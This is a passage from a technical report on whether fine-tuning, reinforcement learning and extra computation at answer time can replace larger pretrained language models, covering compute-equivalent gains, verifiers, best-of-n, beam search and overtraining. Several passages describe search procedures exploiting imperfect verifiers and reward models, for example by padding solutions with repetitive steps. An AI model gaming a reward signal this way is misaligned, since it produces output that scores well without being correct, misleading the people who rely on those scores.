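| Prompting | Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, about 2 on some others | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Scaffolding (programs that run a model many times and pass information between runs) | LATS, an agent that searches through possible solutions | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 times higher |
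| Choosing among solutions | Verification | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Data for fine-tuning | Orca, a 13B model trained on explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | About 10 | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most techniques were worth more than a 5-fold increase in pretraining compute, and many were worth more than a 20-fold increase. Epoch AI's web summary of *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* gives a typical range of 5 to 30 times. It puts the one-time cost below 10% of pretraining for every technique, and often below 0.1%. Most techniques didn't change the cost of answering, but some raised it about a hundredfold, and verification raised it even more.

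The typical range of 5 to 30 is not an estimate of what RLHF is worth, because few of the techniques in the survey are instruction tuning or RLHF. InstructGPT is the clearest example of one that is. Orca is instruction tuning by distillation. WebGPT learned from human demonstrations of browsing, and its best version also used a reward model to choose among answers. Prompting and scaffolding need no training, and verification gets much of its benefit from extra computation at answer time. Minerva, a Google model fine-tuned on a large collection of scientific papers using about 10% of the original training compute, is closer to extra pretraining.

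### The estimate for InstructGPT

Davidson and colleagues estimate that InstructGPT's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is over 3,900 for following instructions and over 130 on three benchmarks, with no gain on many others. The first figure comes from OpenAI's preference tests, in which supervised fine-tuning improved on a well-prompted GPT-3 more than a 30-fold increase in model size did. RLHF then added a larger improvement than a 130-fold increase did, and multiplying 30 by 130 gives 3,900.

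This number is hard to take literally. Multiplying the 1.3B model's pretraining compute by 3,900 gives about 29 times what OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-3. The experiment had no model near that large, so the estimate assumes that preference would keep rising with size at the same slow rate. Davidson and colleagues themselves call the measure "overly optimistic", because RLHF trains a model to win this kind of comparison.

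The same data give a better reason to doubt this method. A good prompt improved GPT-3's win rate more than going from 1.3B to 175B parameters did, so the method implies that a prompt a researcher found in about an hour was worth more than a 130-fold increase in compute. A prompt can't add that much knowledge or skill to a network. The method makes almost any improvement look enormous because labelers saw so little difference between small and large untuned models.

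The compute estimate is also too low. From token counts, Davidson and colleagues put InstructGPT's tuning at 0.31% of pretraining compute, but OpenAI's own figures come to 1.8%, which is still a small share. Both give about 0.14% for supervised fine-tuning, so the gap comes from reinforcement learning, which is 0.17% in the estimate and 1.65% in OpenAI's figures. The estimate probably leaves out most of the compute PPO uses, including the compute for generating the answers, scoring them and training on the extra pretraining text.

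### What can go wrong with the measure

The CEG of one technique can vary enormously between tasks. Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use five tools, had a CEG of over 20 on factual questions and arithmetic but no significant gain in translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. Minerva's fine-tuning had an estimated CEG, based on a fitted line, of 1,700 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 5 on the science and mathematics part of MMLU. When Minerva also wrote many solutions and gave the most common answer, the estimate for MATH rose to 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues say that some of these values look implausibly high and that a straight line is probably the wrong model.

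A poorly trained baseline also inflates the estimate. Chain-of-thought prompting had a CEG of about 9 on several tests with Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training data for its size. The estimates were mostly between 1.2 and 2 with Anthropic models that probably had a better balance of data and size, on less mathematical tests. GPT-3 had fewer than two training tokens per parameter, so using it as the baseline also inflates the estimate.

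Chain-of-thought prompting raised the 175B model's accuracy on one test by more than 10 points, yet the Anthropic estimate for that test was 0.05, equivalent to losing 95% of the training compute. Without chain-of-thought prompting, the 175B model had done worse than the 52B one, so the fitted line sloped downwards and higher accuracy corresponded to less compute.

The gains from different techniques also may not add up when the techniques are combined. AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming competitions, used six techniques that together raised a 1B model's success rate from 6.7% to 12.2%, a gain worth about six times the compute. But when its developers added the techniques one at a time, three of the six lowered the score by 0.1 to 0.9 points. Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns from stacking techniques on one task, but had too little data to measure them. Eli and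 Joel, who extended the analysis for SaferAI, reached much the same conclusion and called for experiments on combinations.

No amount of pretraining lets a bare language model run code or look up today's news, because it needs software around it to do so. For abilities like these, the ratio of one training budget to another isn't a useful measure.

The compute saved by distillation depends on whether the teacher model's training is counted. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of an older language model, BERT, with 3% of BERT's training compute. The saving is more than thirtyfold if BERT's training is left out, but DistilBERT learned from BERT, so a developer who had to train both would use 3% more compute than for BERT alone. Orca's CEG of 10 also leaves out its teachers' compute.

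Finally, the CEG can change with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls a technique scale-independent if its CEG is the same at every level of training compute. The CEG would instead grow with compute if, for example, an untuned model gained 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute and a tuned model gained 12.

| Compute (arbitrary units) | Untuned score | Tuned score | CEG |
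|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 36 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 50 | 60 | 10 |

An untuned model would need ten times the compute to match a tuned model trained with 100,000 units. But a developer who wants a smaller model needs to know how much compute tuning saves at the same score. An untuned model needs 100,000 units to score 50 points and a tuned model needs about 14,700, so the saving is only 6.8-fold. The two ratios are equal only if the CEG is constant. Published estimates mostly give the first ratio, but whether tuning can replace size depends on the second.

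### Estimates for reasoning models

InstructGPT's CEG measures the value of tuning a model that has had no tuning. Estimates for reasoning models are closer to the choice developers face now, because they use a baseline of models that had already had ordinary post-training. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's non-reasoning models, then found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score.

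On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, reasoning training improved performance about as much as multiplying pretraining compute by 9. Across several pairs of models and three benchmarks, the estimates of this multiplier ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were based on, so the gain would be very large relative to the compute added.

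But part of the gain comes from thinking for longer. Epoch AI roughly separated the effects of reasoning training and extended thinking using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking, and found that they contributed about equally. Because the gains multiply, a tenfold total gain would mean about 3.2-fold from each. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the gain credited to training also reflects longer answers.

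These estimates depend on guesses about which model each reasoning model came from. For example, OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. The estimates also don't account for other improvements made between the releases.

The benefit was fairly broad. Only about 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI tracked showed almost no improvement, and on most of the others reasoning models scored more than 5 points higher. On AidanBench, a test of creative open-ended answers, o1 and even the smaller o3-mini beat GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning training but probably took more compute to train. However, reasoning models were only slightly better at creative fiction and at guessing where a photograph was taken. Reasoning training works best on tasks with answers that are easy to check, and benchmarks tend to consist of such tasks, so the average probably overstates the gain on everyday requests.

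Later work has not narrowed the estimate much. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that, on three of four measures, reasoning models brought a one-time jump in performance, followed by progress two to three times as fast. On an index combining many benchmarks, Epoch AI puts the best models' progress at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. But developers expanded reinforcement learning and inference-time compute over the same few months, so these trends can't show how much of the improvement is due to training. The three measures that sped up also lean towards mathematics and programming. The fourth, which gives models five attempts at unusual programming tasks and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

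Nobody has a reliable estimate of how fast post-training is improving. Epoch AI concluded in February 2026 that there was too little public data on post-training compute to estimate a trend. The main existing figure was an informal estimate of threefold a year from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it.

### Substitutes and complements

Even a perfectly measured CEG does not show how tuning and size interact, which a developer needs to know. Economists call two goods substitutes if having more of one makes the other less useful, and complements if it makes the other more useful. The invented scores below show three possible interactions. The large model takes ten times as much compute to pretrain as the small one.

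| If tuning and size are | Small, untuned | Small, tuned | Large, untuned | Large, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 40 | 60 | 60 | 65 |
| Independent | 40 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| Complements | 40 | 60 | 60 | 90 |

In all three cases, the tuned small model matches the untuned large one, so the CEG of tuning is 10. But a developer who has already tuned the small model would gain 5 points by tuning the large one instead if tuning and size are substitutes, 20 if they are independent and 30 if they are complements. The cases differ only in the tuned large model's score, which the CEG doesn't use.

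This is the gap between the preference or task claim and the same-tuning claim, and even a CEG of 1,000 would not close it.

Several results suggest that pretraining and post-training are complements, with post-training helping larger models more. Davidson and colleagues note that chain-of-thought prompting usually helps large models more, and that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools. Epoch AI suggests that RLHF and reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on models as small as GPT-2. However, Hou and colleagues found that RLHF helped a 9B model more than a 200B one, as one would expect if the two were substitutes.

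Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward should work better on a stronger base model, because a model learns only from problems where some of its attempts succeed and others fail. Chen and colleagues give the chance of such a mix in $n$ attempts as $1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the chance that one attempt succeeds. With 16 attempts per problem, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries learns from 1.6% of the problems, and a model that succeeds once in ten learns from about 81%, roughly 50 times as many. This advantage disappears once a model solves nearly every problem, so the same training can complement size on hard problems and substitute for it on easy ones.

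### Fitted laws for supervised fine-tuning

A fitted law can describe how size and tuning work together, because it comes from models of several sizes with the same tuning. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, pretrained models of 1B to 16B parameters and fine-tuned them on translation and summarization, with up to 25 million examples. They described the resulting loss by

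$$L(N, D_f) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha} D_f^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the model's size, $D_f$ is the number of fine-tuning examples, and $E$ is the loss that remains however large either becomes.

Under the formula, a model $k$ times smaller needs $k^{\alpha/\beta}$ times as many examples to reach the same loss. If $\alpha$ were 0.2 and $\beta$ were 0.1, a model half the size would need four times as many examples, and a model a tenth of the size would need a hundred times as many.

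Zhang and colleagues fitted a scaling law to fine-tuning results. When they trained only a small add-on to the model, the exponent for model size was clearly larger than the exponent for fine-tuning data, so it would take many extra examples to make up for a smaller model. Extra examples helped more when they trained the whole network. A larger model also usually helped fine-tuning more than a longer pretraining run did. But the exponents varied a lot between tasks, and the law predicted some of the 16B results badly. They had fitted it to only four smaller model sizes, and one of the 16B models had been unstable in pretraining.

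O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, ran a larger set of experiments on four real tasks from customers of the company Baseten. Their main grid had nine models, six from the Qwen3 family (0.6B to 32B) and three from Llama (1B to 8B). They tuned each one both fully and with LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on, and later added mixture-of-experts models of up to 235B. For the six Qwen3 models, they fitted

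$$L(N) = L_\infty + A N^{-\alpha}$$

and found exponents of 0.31 to 0.40 with LoRA and 0.40 to 0.51 with full fine-tuning. At 0.35, a model ten times larger has 55% less of the loss that size can remove. Every model received the same tuning examples, so size clearly still mattered after tuning.

They also tripled the number of examples, from 5,000 to 15,000, for models of 4B, 8B and 14B. Loss fell by about 20% on one task and 8% on another, with little difference between the three sizes. The LoRA exponents imply that doubling the model size would lower the loss by at most 19% to 24%, and by less if much of the loss is in the floor $L_\infty$. On the first task, then, adding 10,000 examples lowered the loss about as much as doubling the model size, so a developer who has the examples but can't afford the larger model can use them instead.

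The larger model would also benefit from those examples, and by the same percentage. A 20% cut lowers a loss of 0.50 by 0.10 and a loss of 0.30 by 0.06. The small model gains more in absolute terms, but the ratio between the two losses stays the same, so whether this counts as substitution depends on which measure we use. The small model never catches up if both keep getting the same data.

These fits have wide margins of error. In a fit to only six model sizes, the full fine-tuning exponent for one task fell from 0.51 to 0.33 when O'Neill and colleagues used each model's best learning rate instead of a fixed one. Loss is also an imperfect measure of quality. It ranked tuned versions of the same model fairly well, but before tuning, some Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size and still did worse on the tasks.

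The gains were also narrow. Training raised scores on the trained task by 0.32 to 0.66 on a scale of 0 to 1 for three of the four tasks, and lowered scores on the other tasks by 0.05 to 0.44. Repeating examples did not substitute for new ones, since loss started to rise after about two passes and the models often got worse at following general instructions. A small model tuned this way might replace a large one on a single task, but it would be a worse general assistant than it was before tuning.

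### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out how reinforcement learning improves with compute. They trained models on mathematics problems with checkable answers, and fitted the share of new problems solved with

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

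Here $C$ is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, $R_0$ is the starting score and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. If $B$ is 1, a run reaches 91% of the possible gain at ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 99% at a hundred times, so the second tenfold increase adds only 8% of the possible gain.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training an 8B model, then continued training to 100,000 GPU-hours. The results closely followed the curve's prediction.

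The ceiling depends partly on the training recipe. Computing the final layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, while many other popular adjustments mainly changed how quickly the model approached it. When a small model stops improving, the cause may therefore be its training recipe rather than its size.

A larger model also raised the performance ceiling. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated to cover this work) reports that a larger mixture-of-experts model matched and then passed the 8B model with one-sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. This suggests that model size and post-training are complements, because the same kind of training achieved more on the larger model. But the two models also differed in architecture, and the one-sixth figure excludes the compute used to pretrain the larger one.

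It is less certain where a given model's ceiling lies, or even whether a developer would ever reach it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler law:

$$R(C) = R_0 + B_{\text{lin}} \log(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

Under this law, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the score, with no ceiling. It can't hold forever, since no model can solve more than 100% of the problems. But the plateau usually appears only beyond the compute budget of most training runs, and before then both laws fit the data almost perfectly. Both also predicted mathematics scores reliably up to about twice the compute used for fitting, but were less accurate for programming and planning. A developer can therefore forecast how much the next doubling of reinforcement learning compute will improve a small model, but not whether further doublings would ever make it match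 a larger one.

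## Can more computation at answer time replace a larger model?

A developer who has trained a small model as far as it will go can still let it work longer on each answer. A small model needs so little computation per token that it can reason at length or try a problem many times. This shifts computation from training, which happens once, to answering, which happens with every question. Whether that is worthwhile depends mostly on how many questions people will ask and how hard they are.

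### Ways to spend the computation

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods by whether the extra tokens go into one long answer, many finished answers, or unfinished answers that compete with one another.

Best-of-n, which Gao and colleagues used to study over-optimization, uses a verifier to score finished answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Majority voting needs no verifier, because it returns the most common final result. Suppose five attempts at a problem end in 12, 15, 12, 9 and 12. Majority voting picks 12. If a verifier gives the 15 a score of 0.9, the 9 a score of 0.1 and the three 12s scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, best-of-n picks 15. A weighted version adds up the scores of matching results, so it picks 12, with a total of 1.2 against 0.9 for 15.

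Beam search starts selecting earlier, before the solutions are complete. It uses a process reward model, a verifier that scores each step of a solution. The model might write 16 possible first steps, and the search keeps the best four. The model then writes four continuations of each, making 16 again, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. This drops bad starts before the model uses much computation on them.

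In sequential revision, a model writes a series of answers, each with its earlier attempts in context. Most models do this poorly without special training.

The last method uses reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length. Without outside direction, the model writes a single chain of thought in which it can try an approach, detect a mistake and start again before it answers. Hariri and colleagues point out that following only one line of work is a weakness, because the model can recover from an early misconception only by correcting itself.

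### A verifier for school mathematics

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) reported the best-known early test. It introduced GSM8K, a set of school math problems that several later experiments used. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models on about 7,500 problems and found that accuracy rose slowly with model size. If the trend continued, a model would need $10^{16}$ parameters to solve 80% of the test problems, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 has.

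They then tried a verifier. They fine-tuned a generator for only two passes over the data, because its solutions became too alike after that. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers labeled a solution correct if it reached the right final answer. The verifier, a second network of the same size, learned to predict these labels. With 6B parameters in each network, using the verifier to choose among 100 solutions slightly beat the fine-tuned 175B model. Davidson and colleagues based their estimate for verification on this result. Cobbe and colleagues compare the benefit to a thirtyfold increase in model size.

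The small system took much less computation to train but more to run. Writing 100 solutions and then scoring them takes about 2.4 trillion operations per token of returned solution, nearly seven times as many as writing one solution with the 175B model. The small system saved about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations in pretraining, which would offset the extra computation for roughly 150 billion tokens of returned solutions, or a billion problems at 150 tokens each. Beyond that, the larger model would have used less computation overall.

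The 175B model also gained from a verifier, and it needed fewer training problems than the smaller model did before verification began to help. When Cobbe and colleagues varied the sizes of the two networks separately, a large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse. Size therefore still mattered, mainly in the network that wrote the solutions.

Generating more solutions improved the 6B system's results only up to about 400 per problem. Beyond that, results got worse, probably because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

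The forecast of $10^{16}$ parameters was far too high. *TinyGSM* (2023) reports 81.5% on GSM8K for a 1.3B model with a verifier. Fine-tuning on problems and solutions written by GPT-3.5-turbo raised the model's score from 44.6% to 68.2%, and using the verifier to choose among its attempts added another 13.3 points, so the larger model's data contributed more than the verifier did.

### Matching a model 14 times larger

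In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) examined when it is better to use more computation at answer time than to use a larger model. They tested Google's PaLM 2-S\* on 500 test questions from the MATH benchmark. They chose mathematics because they expected extra computation to help most when a model already has the necessary knowledge and the difficulty is in drawing inferences from it.

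The researchers had the model attempt each question 2,048 times to measure how hard the question was for that particular model. They then divided the questions into five equal groups by success rate. These groups were better than the difficulty labels that come with MATH at predicting which method would work.

The researchers trained the process reward model without human labels. From each step of a solution, they had the language model finish the problem many times, and they scored the step by the share of correct completions. They had first tried a public set of human labels, but even best-of-n easily exploited a verifier trained on it, perhaps because the labeled solutions came from GPT-4 rather than PaLM 2.

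Beam search was better than best-of-n when the model could write only a few solutions, and often worse when it could write many. On the two easiest groups of questions, a bigger budget made beam search less accurate because it began to exploit the verifier, sometimes by adding repetitive steps with little information and sometimes by cutting a solution to one or two steps. On the third and fourth groups, where the model seldom found a correct solution unaided, beam search consistently did better. No method made much progress on the hardest group.

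An even stronger search method did worse overall. It scored each step after the model had written up to three more steps, which should give a better estimate but takes up to four times as much computation per solution.

For revision, Snell and colleagues trained the model on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. They favored wrong answers worded similarly to the right one, so that the model would learn to correct an attempt rather than start over. Accuracy kept rising even when the chain of revisions grew longer than those in training. But because every earlier answer in the training sequences was wrong, the model also changed about 38% of its right answers into wrong ones. Snell and colleagues therefore used a vote or a verifier to pick an answer from the whole chain. Revisions alone worked best on easy questions, and a mixture of revisions and fresh starts worked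 best on harder ones.

Choosing the best method for each difficulty group saved a lot of computation compared with best-of-n. The paper's summary reports a gain of more than fourfold, while the detailed results show savings of up to fourfold, such as 64 attempts performing as well as 256. These figures exclude the computation needed to estimate a question's difficulty. That estimate used 2,048 attempts, eight times the largest search budget, so a real system would need to judge difficulty with much less computation.

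### The matching rule

To compare extra attempts with extra parameters, Snell and colleagues gave both options the same total computation. Suppose a model has $N$ parameters, trains on $D_{\text{pre}}$ tokens and would generate $D_{\text{inf}}$ tokens over its working life if it answered every question once. Its total cost is $6ND_{\text{pre}} + 2ND_{\text{inf}}$. A model $M$ times larger, trained on the same data, costs $M$ times as much for both parts. If the small model may generate $m$ times as many tokens for the same total, then

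$$6ND_{\text{pre}} + 2N\,m\,D_{\text{inf}} = M\left(6ND_{\text{pre}} + 2ND_{\text{inf}}\right).$$

Subtracting the small model's pretraining from both sides and dividing by $2ND_{\text{inf}}$ gives

$$m = M + 3\,\frac{D_{\text{pre}}}{D_{\text{inf}}}\,(M-1).$$

The first $M$ reflects that each token from the large model takes $M$ times as much computation. The second term is the saving on pretraining, spread over all the tokens the model will ever generate. With light use, the saving per token is large, so each answer can use much more computation. As use grows very heavy, the saving per token approaches zero and $m$ falls towards $M$.

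If $M = 14$ and pretraining used ten times as many tokens as the model will generate, $m = 14 + 3 \times 10 \times 13 = 404$, so the small model can make about 404 attempts at each question. If the model will instead generate ten times as many tokens as it trained on, $m = 14 + 3 \times 0.1 \times 13 = 17.9$, so the small model can make only about 18 attempts.

An invented example shows how much this matters. It assumes that the large model answers once, that the smaller model's attempts are independent, and that a perfect checker picks out any correct attempt.

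| Small model's chance per attempt | With 18 attempts (heavy use) | With 404 attempts (light use) | Large model, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | 100% | 70% |
| 1% | 17% | 98% | 40% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 4% | 10% |

The small model does better on the easy question and worse on the hardest one, whether people use the model lightly or heavily. On the question in between, which model does better depends on how heavily people use it.

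Snell and colleagues found much the same pattern. They tested three levels of use, from lightest to heaviest, at which the rule allows about 258, 63 and 16 times as many tokens. On easy questions with the lightest use, revision was 21.6% more accurate, in relative terms, than the model 14 times larger, and search was 19.1% more accurate. On hard questions with the heaviest use, revision was 37.2% less accurate than the larger model, and search was 52.9% less accurate.

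The 2025 conference version by Snell and colleagues also counts the compute used to run the verifier, which doubles the compute per token. This changes the 3 in the rule to 3/2 and the allowances to 209 and about 16. But it applies the doubling to both models, although the large one used no verifier. If the doubling applied only to the small model, the allowances would be 202 and about 9, so a heavily used small model would find it harder to match the large one than either version of the rule implies.

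The large model was also at a disadvantage because it was a pretrained model that answered each question once, while the small system had training in revision or a trained verifier. The preference result for InstructGPT was similar, in that the small model had help that the large one lacked. The researchers also enlarged the model without giving it more data, which, according to Hoffmann and colleagues' results, is not the best use of a bigger pretraining budget. The comparison is good evidence that extra attempts can beat a larger model that answers once without such help, but it doesn't show how the small model would do against a large one using the same methods.

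Later work with open models reproduced the main finding and made bolder claims. Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute* presents the approach as a complement to ever-larger pretraining budgets. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 1B model beat a 405B model on the same 500 MATH questions, and that a 7B model beat o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The best strategy depended heavily on the model, the process reward model and the difficulty of the problem, so the result may not carry over to other combinations. The process reward model is also a second network that has to run at answer time, and the 1B figure doesn't include its parameters.

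### Finding a right answer and recognizing it

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) distinguished two things that best-of-n needs. The first is coverage, also called pass@k, which is the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct. The second is precision, the ability to identify the correct attempt.

In almost every test, coverage rose steadily as the number of attempts per problem increased, up to as many as 10,000. On MATH, the very small Pythia-160M went from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time scored 43%.

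Precision was much worse on problems that software couldn't check. Brown and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct attempt 128 MATH problems and tried three ways to choose among its answers: a majority vote, a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model.

| Attempts per problem | At least one correct | Best method of choosing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.9% | 40.50% |
| 10,000 | 98.44% | 41.41% |

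With a hundred times as much computation, the model produced a right answer at least once on nearly every problem, but the accuracy of the answer a user would receive rose by less than one point. Voting selects the most common answer, so it misses a correct one that turns up once in a thousand attempts. The reward model could in principle have found that answer, but didn't. On GSM8K, the researchers read 105 of the correct solutions and judged the reasoning sound in over 90%, so at least on that benchmark, most weren't lucky guesses.

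Even a fairly good checker can accept more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose a model is right in 1% of its attempts, and a checker accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. In 10,000 attempts, it would accept about 100 right answers and 495 wrong ones. Only about 17% of the accepted answers would be right, and making more attempts wouldn't change that.

Software tests are better than this but still imperfect. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. In CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, the tests for 35 of the 122 problems with Python solutions rejected at least one solution listed as correct. The 56% on SWE-bench Lite also relied on the benchmark's own tests, while a programmer with a new bug may have no test that shows whether it is fixed.

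The study also compared the 8B and 70B Llama 3 models, giving each the same amount of computation at answer time. This comparison is fairer than the one against a large model that answers once, because both models were instruction-tuned, came from the same family and could make many attempts. The 8B model had higher coverage on GSM8K, MATH and a set of formal proofs, but the 70B model almost always did better on CodeContests.

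Arithmetic helps explain the split. With the same compute, the 8B model gets 8.75 attempts for each one by the 70B model. If the 8B model solves a problem 10% of the time, the 70B model would have to solve it more than 60% of the time to do better. If the 8B model solves it 0.1% of the time, the 70B model needs only 0.9%. The larger model can easily be ten or a hundred times more likely to solve a hard problem, but it has little room for such a gain on an easy one because no success rate can exceed 100%.

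Extra attempts also can't make up for material missing from pretraining. Eight Pythia models, the largest with 12B parameters, solved no CodeContests problems with 10,000 attempts per problem. Google's Gemma-2B, much smaller than the largest Pythia model, solved 7.1% of them. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia had seen too little code.

### Teaching a model to use the time

In all these experiments, a procedure outside the model determined how to spend the extra computation. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to do this itself. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the model learned to break difficult steps into simpler ones, correct its mistakes and change its approach when the current one wasn't working. *o1 a technical primer* describes this as search within the chain of thought, without an explicit search algorithm.

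OpenAI's scores on the 2024 AIME show how much the training mattered.

| Model | One answer | Majority vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

Voting among 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score by 4 points, while a single answer from o1 scored 65 points higher. GPT-4o could use the extra computation only to repeat what it already did. When a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 of o1's answers, the score rose to 93%, so the older methods of choosing among many answers still improved on long reasoning alone.

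OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy improved smoothly both with more reinforcement learning and with more computation at answer time. This is the clearest case of post-training and inference-time compute working together, since the training made the longer answers useful. OpenAI did not disclose o1's size or how many tokens it used, so the result isn't evidence about small models.

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, the philosopher Toby Ord questioned how much OpenAI's charts proved. They plotted accuracy against the logarithm of computation, so a steady upward line can mean that each further gain takes ten times as much computation as the last. Simple repeated attempts can produce a similar line. Ord guessed that o1 did better than brute force, but OpenAI's data weren't enough to determine by how much. The AIME scores above support his guess, because 64 attempts by GPT-4o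 scored far below one by o1, though a strict test would also match the number of tokens.

Recognizing right answers remained a problem for o1 too. OpenAI trained a version for programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allows 50 submissions per problem. For each problem, the system wrote many programs and used tests and a learned score to choose 50. It earned 213 points, compared with 156 for choosing at random. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions, the model scored 362 without any selection, above the gold-medal threshold, so it had evidently written much better programs than the ones it picked.

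Long reasoning reaches a limit as well. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) tested 19 open models and found that accuracy rises with computation and then flattens. Accuracy flattened below $10^{16}$ operations (about 156,000 tokens from a 32B model) on GSM8K and MATH, but kept rising for longer on the harder 2025 AIME. When a problem was beyond a model's ability, more computation didn't make up for that, as Snell and colleagues had also found with their hardest group of problems.

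### Small models trained for many attempts

Snell and Brown took their models as given. A developer who knows in advance that a model will make many attempts might want to train a different one. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, worked out which. They added a term for the number of attempts $k$ to Hoffmann and colleagues' law:

$$L(N,D,k) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{G}{k^{\gamma}}$$

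Here $L$ is based on the chance that at least one attempt is correct. The developer has one fixed budget for training, $6ND$, and another for answering, $2Nk$, so halving the model's size allows twice as much training data and twice as many attempts. Hoffmann and colleagues' law includes only the first benefit, and adding the second favors a smaller model trained on more data. A second version of the law, which predicts accuracy directly, favored even smaller models.

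Developers were already training models on well over 20 tokens per parameter, a practice called overtraining, to make them cheaper to run. Google, for example, trained Gemma-7B on 6 trillion tokens, or about 857 per parameter. Roberts and colleagues argue that allowing a model repeated attempts at a question justifies even more overtraining.

The researchers fitted the law to 106 models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, including 21 overtrained ones that they trained themselves. The overtrained models did best on all eight tasks when every model had the same compute budget for training and the same compute budget for answering. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, an overtrained model with 37M parameters scored 49.9%, while the best conventionally trained model, with 455M parameters, scored 27.3%. By the formulas, the smaller model had trained on about 115 billion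 tokens and could make 27 attempts, compared with about 9 billion tokens and two attempts for the larger one.

On several other tasks, the conventional model used for comparison had 901M parameters. With this training budget, it could have been trained on only about five tokens per parameter, far below the rule of thumb it was supposed to represent. LAMBADA is therefore a fairer test than some of the others.

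The advantage remained after fine-tuning. Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned every model in two ways on each of three question sets and repeated the comparison. These were the scores after training on the answers only.

| Question set | Best overtrained model | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 66.8% (84M) | 57.6% (347M) |
| ARC-Easy | 8.2% (37M) | 3.4% (455M) |
| OpenBookQA | 2.60% (37M) | 0.38% (901M) |

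The models in this comparison were tuned the same way, and the smaller one performed better. The best amount of overtraining was somewhat lower after fine-tuning than before it, which fits earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to tune. But the small models took just as much compute to train because they were trained on more data, so the result supports replacing parameters with more data and more attempts at each answer, not with fine-tuning.

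The evidence from Roberts and colleagues is also limited. No model reached a billion parameters, the tasks were simple, and some of the winning scores are very low. Every score counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, so a user who can't check the answers would get much less from 27 attempts, as Brown and colleagues' results on MATH show. Roberts and colleagues plan to test larger models next.

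### Cost per query and waiting time

The matching rule counts arithmetic operations, but users and developers care about money and time. Repeated attempts can look very good by those measures. Brown and colleagues compared three models on SWE-bench Lite using prices at the time.

| Model | Attempts | Bugs fixed | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | \$10.80 |
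| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | \$39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | \$51 |

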